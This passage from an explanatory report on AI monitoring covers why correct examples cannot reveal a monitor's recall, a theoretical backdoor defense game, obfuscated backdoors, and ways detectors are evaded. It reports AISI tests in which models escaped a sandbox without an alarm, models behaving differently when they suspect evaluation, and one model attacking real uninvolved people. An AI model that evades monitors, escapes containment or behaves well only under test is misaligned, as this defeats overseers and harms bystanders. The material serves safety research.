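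Evidence can also build up over a run. If the steps are independent and each step of a failing run differs from a correct step by a distance of only 0.05, the distance over 20 steps can be as high as $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 0.64. Evidence doesn't build up this way when the failure is a lie in a single sentence.

An attacker can make the distance small on purpose. Suppose an agent can leak a file in 1,000 ways, and the monitor catches 990 of them. If leaks happen by accident and every way is equally likely, recall is 99%. An attacker who knows the monitor will always use one of the other ten, and recall falls to zero. The monitor and the possible failures are the same in both cases, but the attacker has chosen a different $Q$.

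The attacker still has to do harm, which limits the actions they can choose. A transfer to a thief's bank account has to differ from a legitimate transfer in at least the account number. A monitor can detect that difference if it records account numbers and can check who owns them. If it records only the amount and the time of day, the two transfers may look identical.

### Why correct examples can't reveal recall

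A builder can estimate the false positive rate from held-out correct cases because it depends only on $P$. Recall depends on $Q$, and correct cases contain no information about $Q$. Two companies could have the same monitor and the same reference set, yet one could have 100% recall because all its failures fall inside the alarm region, while the other has zero recall because all its failures fall outside it. Any estimate of recall computed from the reference set would be the same for both companies.

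Unlabelled cases from real use aren't enough to determine what share of failures a monitor catches. Suppose a monitor with a 1% false positive rate flags 1.9% of all cases. This would happen if 1% of cases were failures and the monitor caught 91% of them, or if 10% were failures and it caught 10% of them.

Reviewers can look for missed failures in a random sample of unflagged cases. If they check 3,000 and find none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged cases is a failure. That limit is reassuring if failures are common. But if only one case in 10,000 fails, reviewers would find no failures in 74% of such samples even if the monitor caught nothing. Reviewers also have to recognize the failures in their sample, which is hardest when someone has disguised them.

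### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied deliberate failures as a game about functions that take $n$ bits as input and return 0 or 1. It has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class.
2. A random draw from $D$ gives the trigger $x^*$.
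3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $D$.
4. A coin flip determines whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender must tell which it is.

The defender gets a complete description of the function and can run it on random inputs from $D$, which serve as a reference set. The attacker knows the defender's method. A class of functions is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

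The defender acts as a runtime monitor, judging one input at a time. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because Goldwasser and co-authors had shown in 2022 that an attacker can build backdoors that nobody can detect by examining the model without a particular input.

It matters that the attacker chooses $f$ before seeing the trigger. Suppose there are about a million possible inputs, and each function in the class returns 1 on one of them and 0 on the rest. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an $f$ that returns 1 on the trigger and an $f^*$ that returns 1 on some other random input. Whichever way the coin landed, the defender would receive a function with one special input, together with an unrelated input, and could do no better than guess.

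When the attacker has to choose $f$ first, the backdoored function nearly always has to return 1 on the trigger. The original function returns 1 on a random input only once in a million draws, so a defender who raises an alarm whenever the output is 1 almost always wins.

### Defending by learning a copy

If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends on a number called the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For a class with VC dimension $d$, Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

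$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore win almost every time only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

To see why flexible classes are hard to defend, suppose all inputs come from a set of $d$ points, and the class allows every pattern of answers on them. The attacker can start from a random pattern and flip the answer on the trigger. The result is another random pattern, so nothing about it reveals the change.

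When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the defender can learn a copy of the function and flag inputs on which the two disagree. The defender runs the function it received on random inputs, uses the answers to predict what the function should return on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. If the function is clean, the two usually agree. If it has a backdoor, the random inputs will probably miss the few places where it differs from the original, so the copy predicts the original answer while the backdoored function returns a different one.

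For a class with $d = 100$ and a backdoor that changes at most one answer in a million, the proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs. A prediction from clean answers is wrong at most 0.05% of the time, but up to 20% of samples include an input on which the backdoor changed the answer. The defender therefore learns many copies from separate samples and takes a majority vote, so these samples rarely affect the result. The defender's total chance of losing is then about 0.15%.

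The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. However, some classes are efficiently learnable, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples to find a function whose error rate is very likely below any threshold the user sets. Replacing the slow method with such an algorithm gives an efficient defense for every efficiently learnable class.

Learning isn't always necessary. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input bits until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. To change its answer on only a tiny share of inputs, the tree must apply many tests to single them out. The defender can therefore raise an alarm whenever an input reaches a very deep leaf, without running the tree on other inputs. Random inputs rarely trigger this alarm. When all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 30 tests deep receives only one input in $2^{30}$, so in a tree with 1,000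 leaves, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of going that deep.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it is based on how the function computed its answer. It is one of the few such methods that have been proved to work, though the proof is for a much simpler object than a neural network.

### Backdoors that no efficient defender can find

A circuit is a network of logic gates, and circuits of polynomial size can carry out any feasible computation on inputs of a fixed length. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient method can defend the class of polynomial-size circuits if two unproven cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that circuits can be efficiently obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two circuits with the same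 behavior a rewritten version came from.

In the proof, the original function uses a secret key to give answers that look random, and the attacker obfuscates it. The backdoored version contains a modified key that works on every input except the trigger, and a stored wrong answer for the trigger. A third version, used only for comparison, stores the right answer instead. It behaves exactly like the original, so the obfuscator hides the difference between them. It also looks the same as the backdoored version, because the right answer on the trigger looks like a coin flip to anyone who has only the modified key. A defender therefore can't feasibly distinguish the original from the backdoored version.

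With unlimited time, the defender would almost always win this game, since the backdoor changes the function's answer on only one in $2^n$ inputs. The obstacle is therefore different from the total variation bound. The function's description contains all the evidence the defender needs, but no feasible computation can extract it.

An activation monitor can also miss a backdoor simply because the trigger gives no single gate an unusual combination of inputs. In an example Thomas Read found for Christiano and colleagues, the original formula returns 1 when the last two input bits are both 1. A longer formula gives the same answer on every input except the trigger, where all bits but the last are 1. On random inputs, each gate in the longer formula receives every possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight, so a monitor that checked each gate for rare inputs would not flag the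 trigger.

Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the backdoor obvious, because one part of the new form is active on only one input in $2^{n-1}$. Looking at all the gates together would also help, because the trigger activates a long chain of intermediate results that are rarely all active at once. The example is therefore a warning about monitors that examine each part of a model separately, as the customer-service monitor does before it adds up its results.

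### What the random trigger leaves out

Christiano and colleagues intend the game as an analogy for a model that cooperates during training but not afterwards. The original function represents a fully cooperative model, and the trigger represents an input on which the real model stops cooperating. They point out that the analogy is flawed because nothing makes such a model's triggers random. The model's bad behavior would come from its architecture and training data.

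This weakens the case for learning a copy. If ordinary training produced the bad behavior, training a second model in a similar way may produce it again, and the two models will agree when they should differ. They can also agree on unintentional mistakes, because both are likely to fail on the questions that are hardest to learn. But in the game, the trigger is no harder than any other input, so a copy that is accurate on average is probably right about it.

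The requirement that backdoors change very few answers is also strict for flexible models. If a class had a VC dimension of ten billion, the general guarantee would cover only backdoors that changed far fewer than one answer in ten billion. The theorem describes the worst case, so a method might still work on a real model whose backdoor changes more answers than that.

The result on circuits doesn't transfer directly either. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, though a trained network may well be obscure in a looser sense. Developers also have information that the defender in the game lacks, including the training data and the whole training process. In the proof, a defender with the original secret key could easily find the trigger by computing the right answer and comparing it with the circuit's output. It is an open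 question whether training records can serve as such a key for a neural network.

### Replies to an adversary

Researchers have evaded activation detectors by optimizing either inputs or models against them. The earlier example of a model trained to disguise its activations shows that a model can evade one score and still be caught by others, but an attacker may know about several scores.

One response is to monitor signals other than activations, such as the files an agent changes, the servers it contacts and the state of the database afterwards. The alert that exposed the attack on Hugging Face concerned the use of credentials. An attacker may be able to change a model's activations freely, but can't steal a file without something reading it. Records of these actions still may not distinguish theft from legitimate work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes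 many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

For *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI asked models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, and tested a monitor that saw only their actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the results. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts made by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 had its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations.

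These results suggest that a more capable model can leave less evidence in its actions. They don't come from a monitor built from correct behavior, but such a monitor would have to work with the same evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's tests, that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

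Another response is to combine detectors, so that a failure has to appear normal by every measure. Adding a source of information can never reduce the total variation distance, but combining scores poorly can lose the benefit. In tests on Mistral 7B, EleutherAI averaged a Mahalanobis score based on activations with one based on attribution. On the sentence-implication task, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.568 for activations alone. On the hemisphere task, it had 0.851, compared with 0.988 for activations alone. Over all tasks, the combined score had 0.843, compared with 0.871 for activations alone.

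Combining detectors is also less useful against an adversary than against accidents. If two detectors independently each miss half of accidental failures, together they miss a quarter. An attacker who finds a method that both detectors miss will use it every time. Adding the second detector makes such a method harder to find, but the defender usually doesn't know how much harder.

Developers can also test a detector against an attacker who knows it and tries to evade it. The backdoor game assumes this kind of attacker, but most tests of anomaly detectors don't include one. For example, EleutherAI used a Mahalanobis distance to detect adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The AUROC was about 0.8 for a standard classifier, depending on the layer. For a classifier trained to resist such images, the distance did no better than chance, and a score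 based on attribution did slightly better. The attacks targeted the classifiers and not the detectors, so even the 0.8 applies only to attackers who ignore the monitor.

If the attackers in such a test succeed, the developer has found a failure that the monitor misses. If they fail, more skilled attackers, or the same ones with more time, might still succeed. The developer also has to tell the attackers what to aim for, so the test covers only the kinds of harm that someone has thought of.

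### Reference examples from a model that suspects a test

A reference set can mislead a monitor even when every example in it is correct. Many reference runs come from test environments, where developers can check the outcome. If the model behaves well in those runs partly because it suspects it is being tested, the good behavior may not continue in real use.

Current models often have this suspicion. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one of AISI's tests before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. That figure doesn't show that the suspicion changed the model's behavior, but Anthropic's audit gives some evidence that it can. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge rated how far awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. The rating passed Anthropic's cutoff in 43% of transcripts for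 Mythos 5.2 and 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear how common this was, and that the company barely estimated whether awareness made behavior better or worse.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Later models behaved better. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's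 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The effect on a monitor depends on whether its features reflect the suspicion. If they do, a run in real use may look unusual just because the suspicion is absent, and the monitor will flag correct runs along with failures. The usual remedy is to add harmless runs from real use to the reference set, but this also makes the absence of suspicion count as normal, which removes the one sign that the good behavior might not last. If the features don't reflect the suspicion, the monitor never has that sign, and it will catch a failure only if something else about the run looks unusual.

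A builder could limit the reference set to runs in which the model showed no suspicion of being tested, but at AISI's rate only about 40 runs in 1,000 would qualify. A conformal threshold for a 1% false positive rate needs at least 99 held-out cases, so setting it would require about 2,500 runs. The few that qualified might also be unusual in other ways, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down. Real use would supply more suitable runs, but outcomes there are harder to verify.
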